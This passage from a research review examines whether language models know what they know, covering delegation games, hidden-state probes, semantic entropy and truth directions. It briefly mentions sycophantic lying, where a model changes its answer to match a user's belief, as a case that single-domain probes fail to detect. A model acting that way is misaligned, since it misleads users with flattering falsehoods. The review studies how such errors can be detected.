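Training could have damaged any self-knowledge the models had, so Xiao and colleagues also had five smaller models judge their own and one another's answers without any training. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five. Its AUROC for Mistral-7B's answers was 0.844, compared with 0.633 when Mistral-7B judged its own.

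A record of past performance was more useful for predicting a model's correctness than being that model. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models, including its own. This predictor reached an AUROC of 0.867 on Qwen3-8B's own correctness, compared with 0.835 for a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's record. On Phi-3-mini, whose record was not in the training data, it reached 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. Some of this gain may come from having more examples. As with P(IK), ranking transferred to a new dataset better than calibration did. On trivia questions, the predictor trained on MMLU ranked answers as well as one trained on trivia, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023. Recalibrating on 5% of the trivia data removed most of the difference.

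These averages could hide a small amount of privileged access. Models tend to get the same questions right, so a predictor that tracks one model's knowledge will also do well on another's. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed in this sense on about 80% of factual questions. They trained probes to predict a model's correctness from either its own hidden states or another model's, with only the question as input. Across all questions, a model's own hidden states generally gave no clear advantage. On the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, they gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics.

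That subset exaggerates the advantage because it consists of the questions where the other model's success or failure is misleading. But the selection alone does not create an advantage. If it did, one should also have appeared in mathematics. So the models probably have some private information about whether they know a fact, though it adds little on ordinary questions.

Kadavath and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different data. A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on trivia questions that only A answered correctly and 0.41 on those that only B answered correctly. B's average was 0.48 on the questions only B answered correctly and 0.41 on those only A did. They also trained each model to predict which questions the other could answer. B predicted its own knowledge better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846, but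 A predicted its own knowledge no better than B did.

Studies of how well models predict their other behaviour also disagree. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models that saw a record of their own past behaviour predicted their future behaviour worse than an outside model with the same record (a correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the outside model). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own responses and each other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even when those models were stronger. None of these results is specifically about knowing facts.

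### Tests that don't ask for confidence

A model's stated confidence is hard to interpret because the model may have learned from its training text how confident people usually sound. Instead of using such reports, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts experiments in which animals can show uncertainty by opting out of a difficult trial.

In the Delegate Game, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate. The aim is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. The model has already seen how well the teammate does on similar questions, so it should delegate a question when the teammate is more likely to get it right. Ackerman knew from an earlier test which questions each model could answer.

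A model could also do well by delegating any question that looks hard. Ackerman therefore measured the partial correlation between delegation and earlier mistakes, controlling for factors such as topic, question length and, on the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, many correlations were statistically significant, but the highest was only 0.3. Few models showed the effect on all four sets.

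Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also tested whether models tended to delegate multiple-choice questions when their probabilities were spread over several options. The correlation between this spread and delegation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. So some models seem to use a signal related to their uncertainty, though that signal is an imperfect guide to whether they are right.

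The newest models in the study date from August 2025. Newer models generally did better than older ones, so current models may well do better still. Results in the game also depend on a model's willingness to delegate. Some models rarely delegated even when the teammate had answered every earlier question correctly, which would hide any self-knowledge they had.

A second game tested whether models can predict what they would have answered. The model sees a question from the earlier test without its old answer, is told that answer was wrong, and has to give a different one. To do this deliberately, it must work out what it probably said before. Models sometimes change answers for no good reason, so Ackerman compared the results with a version that told the model its earlier answer had been lost in transmission. Some recent models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong,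 but the effect was modest. The models that did well at this game did not always do well at delegating.

### Knowing the answer or judging the question

Suppose a model abstains when asked who was mayor of a small village in 1962. It may have failed to retrieve the name, or it may have learned that hardly anyone can answer questions like this. The output would be the same in either case. Obscure facts are usually the ones a model lacks, so a model could score well on an abstention benchmark just by abstaining on obscure questions. Its mistakes would mainly involve obscure facts it had memorised and well-known facts it lacked, and benchmarks probably contain few of either.

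The question alone carries a lot of information. For the factual questions, Ghosh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words of each question to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. Without access to the model, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.89 across the models and question sets in their main comparison. Xiao and colleagues' question-only results point the same way, since Llama could predict Qwen's correctness nearly as well as Qwen could.

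Ackerman's controls remove some of these cues, but only the ones a researcher can name and measure. For some models, the controls included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer, which is close to a direct measure of obscurity. A model could still be using a subtler feature of the question.

Another approach is to train models on invented facts. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, trained models of up to about 3 billion parameters on the diaries of fictitious people, each with one to eight entries. They then asked for all of one person's entries in order. The question doesn't indicate how many there are, and general knowledge about which topics are obscure doesn't help. Small models produced a seemingly random number of entries, either leaving some out or making up extra ones. Larger models,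 given enough training data, tended to produce the right number.

This is better evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on what it has stored. But each entry was a separate training document with the person's name at the top, so the name of a person with eight entries appeared in eight documents. The model could therefore use a sufficiently precise signal of the name's familiarity to determine when to stop, without checking whether there was another entry to recall.

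## What probes can read before and after an answer

Behaviour alone rarely shows whether a model abstains because it lacks a fact or because the question looks hard. Researchers use probes to look for the difference in the model's hidden states. Each hidden state reflects only the text up to its own token, so what a probe can detect depends on which token researchers choose. At a person's name, a probe can detect how familiar the person is to the model. At the end of the question, it may also detect whether the model can recall the fact. At the answer, researchers can use a probe to assess the answer given.

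### At the subject's name

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tried to predict how well a model would answer questions about a subject from the subject's name alone. They gave each model the words "This document describes" followed by the name, and averaged the hidden states at the name's last token from three layers about three quarters of the way up the model. They then trained a linear probe on this average to predict the share of questions about the subject that the model answered correctly. The data covered 3,472 subjects, with about five questions each.

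Because the probe predicts a share, it is scored by correlation rather than AUROC. On subjects the probe had not seen, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy ranged from 0.58 to 0.68 across six models with up to 13 billion parameters. Wikipedia page views had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32 with actual accuracy, so the hidden state contains much more than a rough measure of fame. Even a correlation of 0.68 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, though some of that is noise because there were so few questions per subject.

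The probe gives one score per subject, whatever the question. It might estimate that a model will answer 55% of questions about Napoleon correctly, but it can't show whether the model knows which military academy he attended.

The probe that Srinivas and colleagues used to tell real names from invented ones also reads the name's last token. Its AUROC was above 0.90 for Pythia models with more than 2 billion parameters and was highest just before the middle layer. This task is easier than predicting accuracy, because the invented names were almost absent from the training text. Another language model generated the invented names, so the probe may also have picked up something about their style, although the researchers asked for names with similar backgrounds to the real ones.

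The researchers trained a second probe on the hidden state just before the completion, to predict whether the model would continue with something specific, such as "Victoria", or something generic, such as "a region in Australia". A language model labelled the completions as specific or generic, and its labels matched those of human annotators 87% of the time. The probe was no better than chance in early layers but did well in later ones, especially in the 12-billion-parameter model. It did worse when the researchers sampled the next token at random instead of taking the most probable one, probably because the hidden state can't contain the result of a random draw that hasn't happened yet.

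### At the end of the question

Language models can often recall one fact about a subject but not another. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, collected facts about footballers, films, cities and songs. For 1,865 of their 3,669 subjects, Google's Gemma 2 2B recalled at least one fact and failed to recall at least one other. The researchers therefore read the hidden state at the end of prompts such as "The director of the movie Inception is", where the model has processed both the subject and the relation.

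The probe reached a test AUROC of 0.896 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.903 on Gemma 2 9B. In the Pythia family, it reached only 0.551 on the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, but 0.842 to 0.857 on the three models with at least 1.4 billion. On an untrained Pythia 1.4B, the probe did no better than its baseline, but its accuracy rose quickly early in training.

These figures measure how well the probe separates facts labeled known from facts labeled forgotten, not right answers from wrong ones. The researchers labeled a fact known if more of the answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most probable predictions than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary, and forgotten if the reverse was true. A model could rank the right director 400th, name someone else, and still count as knowing the fact. The labels also contrast two extremes, which makes them easier to tell apart.

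The probe still worked after small changes to the prompt. Its AUROC on Gemma 2 2B fell no lower than 0.871 when the prompt put the subject in quotation marks or included an unrelated sentence about a cat. The AUROC fell to 0.771 when the prompt began with other facts about the same subject. This larger drop is a weakness if the aim is to judge one fact at a time, because real conversations often contain several facts about the same person.

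Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, did use right and wrong answers as labels. They gave 60,000 questions from TriviaQA, a widely used set of trivia questions, to six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and read the hidden state at the last token of each question. Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be. It averages the hidden states for questions the model got right (μ_right) and for those it got wrong (μ_wrong), and scores a new question by its position along the line between the two:

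w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here h is the new hidden state and μ is the midpoint between the averages. On TriviaQA, the AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.83. About 2,560 examples were enough to match the result from the full training set.

The researchers compared the probe with a classifier given only a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model. On TriviaQA, this text classifier did better for five of the six models. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it scored 0.852 and the probe scored 0.804. So a good score on familiar kinds of questions doesn't show that a probe has found information available only inside the model, because the probe may have learned which topics the model is weak on.

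The probe did better when the researchers moved both classifiers to new kinds of questions without retraining.

| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Year a notable person was born | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Maths word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a signal about the model's own competence that the question's text lacks. This seems right, but the signal could be mostly familiarity. The birth-year questions all have the same form and differ mainly in the person they ask about. Among Mistral 7B's correct answers, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. A probe that only tracked how familiar a name was to the model could do well on the questions about people and cities, but would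 be of little use for maths problems.

Question length is another possible shortcut. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also trains probes to predict success before the model answers, and it includes a baseline that uses only the number of words in the prompt.

### At the answer

Early probes were trained on finished statements. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) recorded a model's hidden states as it processed true and false statements on six topics, then trained a small neural network on those states to classify the statements as true or false. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), which retested the method, the original study used two models of about 7 billion parameters, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. The classifier was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about one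 topic. It labelled between 71% and 83% of statements correctly, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Despite the paper's title, the experiment did not involve intent to deceive.

A chat model usually wraps its answer in other words, as in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that a probe's performance depends heavily on which of these words it reads. They let four Mistral and Llama models answer freely, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained linear probes at different tokens. Probes worked best at the exact answer tokens (here "Hartford"), meaning the tokens that, if altered, would change whether the answer is right. The table gives the AUROC for two chat models on trivia, working out whom a pronoun refers to, and maths.

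| Where the probe reads | Mistral 7B: trivia | Pronouns | Maths | Llama 3 8B: trivia | Pronouns | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| No probe: lowest token score within the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

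The signal is already fairly strong at the end of the question. It weakens as the model starts its sentence, peaks at the exact answer, then drops and partly recovers by the end of the response. This makes sense if the hidden states at other tokens mostly encode what the model has to write next. For trivia on Llama, the probe does only slightly better than the model's own token scores (0.83 compared with 0.79), so much of what it reads there is also available from the output.

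Orgad and colleagues also tested which errors a probe can recognise. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. Probes identified questions that drew more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. So hidden states show fairly clearly when a model is guessing at random, but much less clearly when it has settled on one wrong answer.

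A probe applied at the answer may not always measure whether the answer fits the question. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 models and four sets of questions by blocking attention to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". In some cases the probe's prediction of whether the answer was correct flipped. In the rest it stayed the same, and it changed little even when the model was given the answer without the question. In those cases the probe apparently relied on the answer itself. It might, for instance, have learned that some kinds of answers are usually wrong.

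When a probe's verdict depended on the question, the subject tended to be better known and the answer was more often right. Luo, Peng and colleagues infer that probes use the link between question and answer when the model has the knowledge, and the answer alone when it doesn't. Part of this pattern could come from how they sorted the cases. If blocking the question usually pushes the probe towards "wrong", most verdicts that flip will have started as "right", and those answers are more likely to be accurate. Even so, adjusting how strongly the answer attends to the question, based on the predicted type of case, raised the AUROC by 3 to 9 points over an ordinary probe in their main comparison.

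### Semantic entropy

If a model gives different answers each time it is given the same question, it is probably guessing. Semantic entropy, the measure used in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, quantifies this variation in three steps.

First, researchers sample several answers to the same question, typically ten, with enough randomness that they can differ. Next, they group the answers by meaning. A second language model checks each pair, and two answers belong together only if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in one group, but "Paris" and "somewhere in France" do not, because the second doesn't imply the first. Last, they measure how evenly the answers are spread over the groups:

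H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Here p_k is the share of answers in group k, and the sum runs over all the groups. (Another version weights each answer by its token probability instead of counting answers.) Suppose we ask a model where three people were born and get these results:

| Person | Ten sampled answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | Honolulu 10 | 0 |
| Brenda Johnston | Portland 5, Chicago 3, Denver 2 | 1.03 |
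| Someone even more obscure | ten different cities | 2.30 |

For Johnston, the sum is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03.

The grouping matters because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose the ten answers about Obama were "Honolulu" four times, "Honolulu, Hawaii" three times and "He was born in Honolulu" three times. If we treated each wording as a separate answer, the entropy would be 1.09, and the model would look less certain about Obama than about Johnston.

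Semantic entropy needs no answer key, but it can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time, because the entropy is then zero. It also takes 5 to 10 times as much computation per question. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical method that reaches the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average, though it still needs more than one.

### Predicting semantic entropy from a single pass

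In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer. They sampled ten answers to each training question, calculated the entropy, and labelled it high or low, choosing the cutoff that made the values within each group as similar as possible. Once trained, the probe needs no further sampling. They used four question sets and five models, from the small Phi-3 Mini to Llama 3 70B.

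The probes predicted whether entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 when reading near the end of a short answer. They did only slightly worse when reading the last token of the question, before any answer existed. Some of the highest scores are misleading. Many questions in one biomedical set call for a yes or no, which leaves little room for answers to vary, so a probe could do well by recognising yes-or-no questions.

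To check that the probes weren't just responding to the type of question, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B the same trivia questions with a passage that contained the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimate of the chance of high entropy, which had mostly been around 0.9, also fell, although the probe had been trained without such passages. Since the questions were unchanged, the probe must have responded to something other than their type. Repeating the test with irrelevant passages would show whether it responded to the presence of the answer or just to the extra text.

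A model's answers can have low entropy and still be wrong, so Kossen and colleagues also tested how well the entropy probes detect wrong answers, comparing them with probes trained directly on right and wrong answers. The two did about equally well on the kinds of questions used in training, but the entropy probes had a higher AUROC on new kinds, by 2 to 11 points depending on the model. They suggest this is because entropy is a property of the model itself, whereas correctness also depends on the world and on how reliable the answer key is. A probe trained on correctness may also learn which topics are easy in its training set, which may not help on other questions. Neither kind of probe detected wrong answers as well as semantic entropy calculated from ten sampled answers.

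### Choosing where to read

The reading point with the highest AUROC isn't necessarily the best, because the probes in these studies predict different things. Probes that distinguish common names from invented ones score above 0.90 at the name, and probes that distinguish a model's best-recalled facts from its worst score nearly 0.90 at the end of the prompt. Probes that separate right trivia answers from wrong ones score lower at the end of the question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report 0.73 to 0.83, and Orgad and colleagues report a similar 0.76 to 0.77. Orgad and colleagues' comparison shows most reliably how much waiting for the answer helps, because it keeps the models, questions and labels the same. In that comparison, waiting adds 6 to 9 points on trivia.

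Part of that gap is unavoidable. Suppose a model samples its answers and gets a question right half the time. The hidden state at the end of the question is the same on every attempt, so a probe there must give the right and wrong answers the same score. A probe at the answer can give them different scores.

Probing earlier has practical advantages, though. With a probe at the end of the question, a system can stop a likely confabulation before the model writes it, or send the question to a search tool. With a probe at the subject's name, developers can find out which subjects a model knows poorly without writing questions about each one. A probe at the exact answer requires locating that answer within the response, which Orgad and colleagues did with a language model.

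### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use, as with the invented names in Pythia. Gottesman and Geva found a related case when they fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about a single subject. The training improved the model's answers about that subject but damaged its answers about others. For 85 of these other subjects, average accuracy fell from 50% to 24%, while the average probe score changed only from 0.46 to 0.49. When the researchers copied each of these subjects' hidden states from a middle layer into the second-last layer, skipping the layers between, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The hidden states still contained the facts, but the later layers had stopped using them, so the probe correctly measured what the model stored but failed to predict the drop in accuracy.

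Orgad and colleagues used their probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. Accuracy improved most where the model itself did not favor the right answer, by 30 to 40 points in some groups. As with Gekhman and colleagues' classifier, some of the probe's ability to pick the right answer may have come from its training labels.

Some evidence is consistent with models using these signals to abstain. In Gottesman and Geva's study, models hedged more often on subjects with low probe scores. Some of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested occasionally replied "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them for an answer, and those questions had lower scores on average than questions they answered incorrectly. But the researchers had counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when training the probe, which would tend to lower the scores of such questions anyway.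 Obscure subjects could also produce both low scores and abstention without one causing the other. Testing whether a model relies on the signal requires changing its hidden state and checking whether it then answers a question it would otherwise have declined.

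## Whether probes read truth or only recall

A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones may be detecting recall rather than truth. Models usually draw on stored information about the subject when they answer correctly but not when they confabulate, so a probe that detected only recall would still get most cases right. To tell the two apart, researchers need cases where a model recalls real information about the subject but still answers incorrectly.

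### Sorting errors by how much they depend on the subject

Cheang and colleagues looked for such cases. In their example, associating Obama with Chicago can lead a model to give the wrong birthplace, but it can also help the model answer other questions correctly, such as where he taught law. Claude 3.5 Haiku may have made the same kind of error when it credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write.

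The experiments themselves covered only four facts about people: father, mother, spouse and date of birth. Two base models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral 7B, completed prompts such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". For each wrong answer, the researchers ran the prompt again and blocked attention to the subject's tokens, so that the rest of the prompt could not draw on the name. They then measured how far the model's next-token probabilities had moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

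JS(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

Here P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, and H is entropy, calculated with the same formula as semantic entropy but over possible next tokens. The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if the two distributions have no token in common.

The researchers counted an error as association-driven if the probabilities moved more than they did for the average correct answer, and as unassociated otherwise.

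| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Association-driven errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. It is an average, so some correct answers also fall below it, and the unassociated group probably includes errors where the model relied on the subject to some extent. A large shift also doesn't prove that the model had stored anything about the person, because a model that picks a Norwegian first name for the father of someone with a Norwegian surname is relying on the subject too.

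### How well detectors catch each kind of error

The researchers tested several detectors on each kind of error separately, against an equal number of correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA.

| Signal | Association-driven errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
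| Token probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Consistency of five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Every detector did well on unassociated errors and poorly on association-driven ones. Page views, which don't depend on the model, detected unassociated errors almost as well as the best probe. Much of what the probes detect in those cases could therefore be familiarity. Orgad and colleagues' probes were similarly weak on questions where a model kept giving the same wrong answer.

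Association-driven errors mostly concern well-known people. For the least viewed subjects, 5% of LLaMA's answers were right, 1% were association-driven errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most viewed, 52% were right, 14% were association-driven errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Association-driven errors therefore made up about 1% of all errors about the least viewed subjects and 29% of those about the most viewed.

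The difference also affects training. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to abstain on 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, the model abstained on 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors, compared with 28% of those that had produced association-driven errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. It apparently could not distinguish association-driven errors from correct answers. When trained on association-driven errors instead, it abstained on only 33% even of the questions that had produced that kind of error.

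### Which findings follow from the sorting

Association-driven errors are defined as those on which blocking attention to the subject has a large effect. The model also passes more information from the subject to the last token when it makes these errors, which the researchers acknowledge is unsurprising given this definition.

Another experiment, offered as independent confirmation, corrupted the hidden states at the subject. This changed the output a lot for right answers and association-driven errors, but much less for unassociated errors. The confirmation is weaker than it seems, because those states can influence later tokens only through attention. Corrupting them should therefore matter most in the cases where blocking that attention did.

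The link with popularity is separate evidence because the sorting did not use page views. The length (norm) of the subject's hidden-state vectors is also separate evidence. It was nearly the same for association-driven errors as for right answers, but about 5% smaller for unassociated errors in LLaMA's middle layers.

The probe results depend only partly on how the errors were sorted. The sorting picked out errors that depend on the subject as strongly as right answers do, so a probe that detects only this dependence was bound to fail on them. But the hidden states could still have contained a signal of truth, and each probe had 2,000 labelled examples to learn it from. The best probe reached 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), which is a weak signal but better than chance.

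So these hidden states mainly reflect recall, as the paper's title says, but perhaps not only recall. The probes used hidden states from the prompt, whereas Orgad and colleagues' probes did best on those from the answer. Gekhman and colleagues found that a classifier can score a right answer above wrong ones even when the model almost never produces the right one. This finding, which *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) also cites, would be hard to explain if the hidden states contained only the association behind the model's usual answer. Both models in the main experiment are small by current standards, and neither is a chat model, so hidden states in the leading models could reflect recall to a different degree.

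### Early tests on new kinds of statements

If a probe detects truth in general, it should keep working when the subject matter changes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested this by rebuilding Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA 30B. After training on other topics, the classifier labelled 81–83% of scientific statements correctly. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy was only 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. This suggests that it partly ignored the "not". Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised that accuracy to only 53–60%.

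They also give a reason to expect such failures. Researchers can only train a probe on statements whose truth or falsity they are sure of, and the true ones tend to have other things in common. For example, they may be commonly believed or easy to verify online. A probe that detected what people commonly believe would do well on these statements but would label popular misconceptions as true.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, answered the objection about negation. They found two directions in the hidden states. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a "not", while the other reverses when a statement is negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two, which explains why it fails on negated ones. Their classifier distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. This addresses one way a probe can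 confuse truth with grammar, but it doesn't show that the first direction would detect errors the model itself makes through association.

### Transfer between tasks

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven sets of questions and tested each on all seven. They used answers the models had generated. Probes transferred among three sets of general factual questions, but not between those and biology or maths. Training on the six other sets at once didn't solve the problem, and neither did replacing the linear probe with a more complex network.

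The researchers attribute this to the directions the probes learned. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For most pairs it was below 0.5, and the more similar pairs tended to transfer better. But "orthogonal" is too strong for some of these pairs. Two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional hidden states typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, so a similarity of 0.4 would indicate considerable overlap. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower similarities in five other models between directions for science questions, biology questions and popular misconceptions. None exceeded 0.31, and most were below 0.17.

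Probes generalise better when they are trained on more varied data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, first trained a probe on a single set of questions about misconceptions. It was 82% accurate on that set but averaged only 54% on eight others, while asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63% in both cases. When they trained on more than 40 datasets, accuracy on new kinds of tasks rose to about 70%, and ten examples per dataset were enough for the probe to perform well. The wrong answers came from multiple-choice options, altered text or other language models, not from the model being probed, so the probe may be better at detecting falsehoods from other sources than at detecting the model's own mistakes.

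### General and specific directions together

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case for a general truth signal. They argue that models have both general and domain-specific directions for truth, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of them. A probe's failure on other domains therefore doesn't rule out a general direction.

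The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and five types of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others. They failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to match what a user believes. But a single probe trained on all five types and sycophantic lying did well on every one.

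Ying and colleagues also argue that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor way to compare probes. In their data, the hidden states have 8,192 dimensions but vary mostly along fewer than 100. Two probes can differ in all the other dimensions and still give nearly the same scores. They therefore weight the comparison by how the test data vary:

similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the two probes' directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. That is not very surprising, because the formula is the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect on a test and another gives similar scores, the other will do well too. The result still shows that directions that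 look nearly orthogonal can work as almost the same probe, but it does not overturn the failed transfers that Azizian and colleagues measured directly.

The model may not use the general direction. In a steering experiment on Llama 8B, domain-specific directions slightly raised the odds of a right answer over a wrong one, by about 5% on average, while the general direction slightly lowered them, by about 7%.

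These findings are compatible with Cheang and colleagues' because the two groups tested different kinds of falsehoods. Gemini, another language model, wrote most of the statements in the five types as true and false pairs. A model that has stored the boiling point of water can identify a statement giving another temperature as false because the two conflict. In an association-driven error, the stored information itself leads the model to the wrong answer, so a probe may have no conflict to detect.

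### Transfer on a model's own answers

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained probes to predict whether three small chat models would answer questions correctly. When trained on one of three sets of factual questions and tested on another, a probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of its advantage over always predicting the more common outcome, while probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B lost most of theirs. Meta trained Llama 3 to abstain on questions it answered confidently but wrongly, and Kazei found no equivalent training in the reports on the other two models. Such training might strengthen a signal that carries over between question sets, but a comparison of three models can't establish this.

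Kazei also tested Qwen on obscure questions alone, which limits how much a probe can gain from familiarity. On these questions, the probe did no better than classifiers that used only the wording, topic and other features of the question. The test had only 153 questions, so it could have missed a small advantage for the probe.

Probes often transfer well between tasks that require similar abilities. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports good transfer in both directions between school and olympiad maths problems, and *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports fairly good transfer between programming benchmarks. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia probe failed on maths word problems, but it predicted success on short sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" much better than their other methods did. A model may be able to recall the answer to a short sum,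 but it has to work through a word problem in several steps.

Similarity between tasks can't fully explain when probes transfer, though, because transfer sometimes works in only one direction. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), probes predicted how a model would judge its own answer when asked to check it. A probe trained on questions about whether one sentence follows from another reached an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia, but a probe trained on trivia reached only 0.587 on those questions. The domain can matter even among factual questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested classifiers built on individual neurons across six areas of knowledge in five models, and concluded that different areas involve different neurons.

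Successful transfer doesn't prove that a probe reads truth either. According to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), flawed correctness labels can create a probe signal that persists in transfer tests, and simple features of the visible answer can predict correctness as well as a probe does.

### What a low or high score supports

A rough calculation from Cheang and colleagues' figures shows how differently a user should treat low and high scores. At its middle threshold, their probe for unassociated errors caught 86.7% of them and wrongly flagged 7.5% of right answers. Suppose it also flags 7.5% of association-driven errors, since the fine-tuned model treated them much like right answers. Applied to all of LLaMA's answers, it would give these results:

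| | Low score (flagged) | High score (accepted) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 263 | 3,243 |
| Association-driven errors | 105 | 1,301 |
| Unassociated errors | 6,399 | 982 |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 96% | 41% |

A low score is therefore good evidence that the model is guessing, though the evidence is weaker where the model is usually right. For the most viewed subjects, about 89% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

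A high score suggests that the model is drawing on stored information about the subject, but that information may not answer the question. For the most viewed subjects, 27% of the accepted answers would still be wrong, and about three quarters of those errors would be association-driven. Raising the threshold would not help much, because association-driven errors score about as high as right answers. A user who needs to rely on an accepted answer would still need to check it against an outside source.

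Both inferences apply only to the kinds of questions on which developers have tested the probe. A probe that still ranks answers well on a new task may need a new threshold. *Grounding Probes* (2026) found this for probes that detect a different property, whether a supplied text supports an answer. On a new question set, their AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943, but the default threshold didn't carry over.

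Azizian and colleagues wanted a correctness probe to accept no more than 30% of the wrong answers on a task it had not seen. With the default threshold, it accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious method they tried reduced the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of right answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

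## Features for known and unknown names

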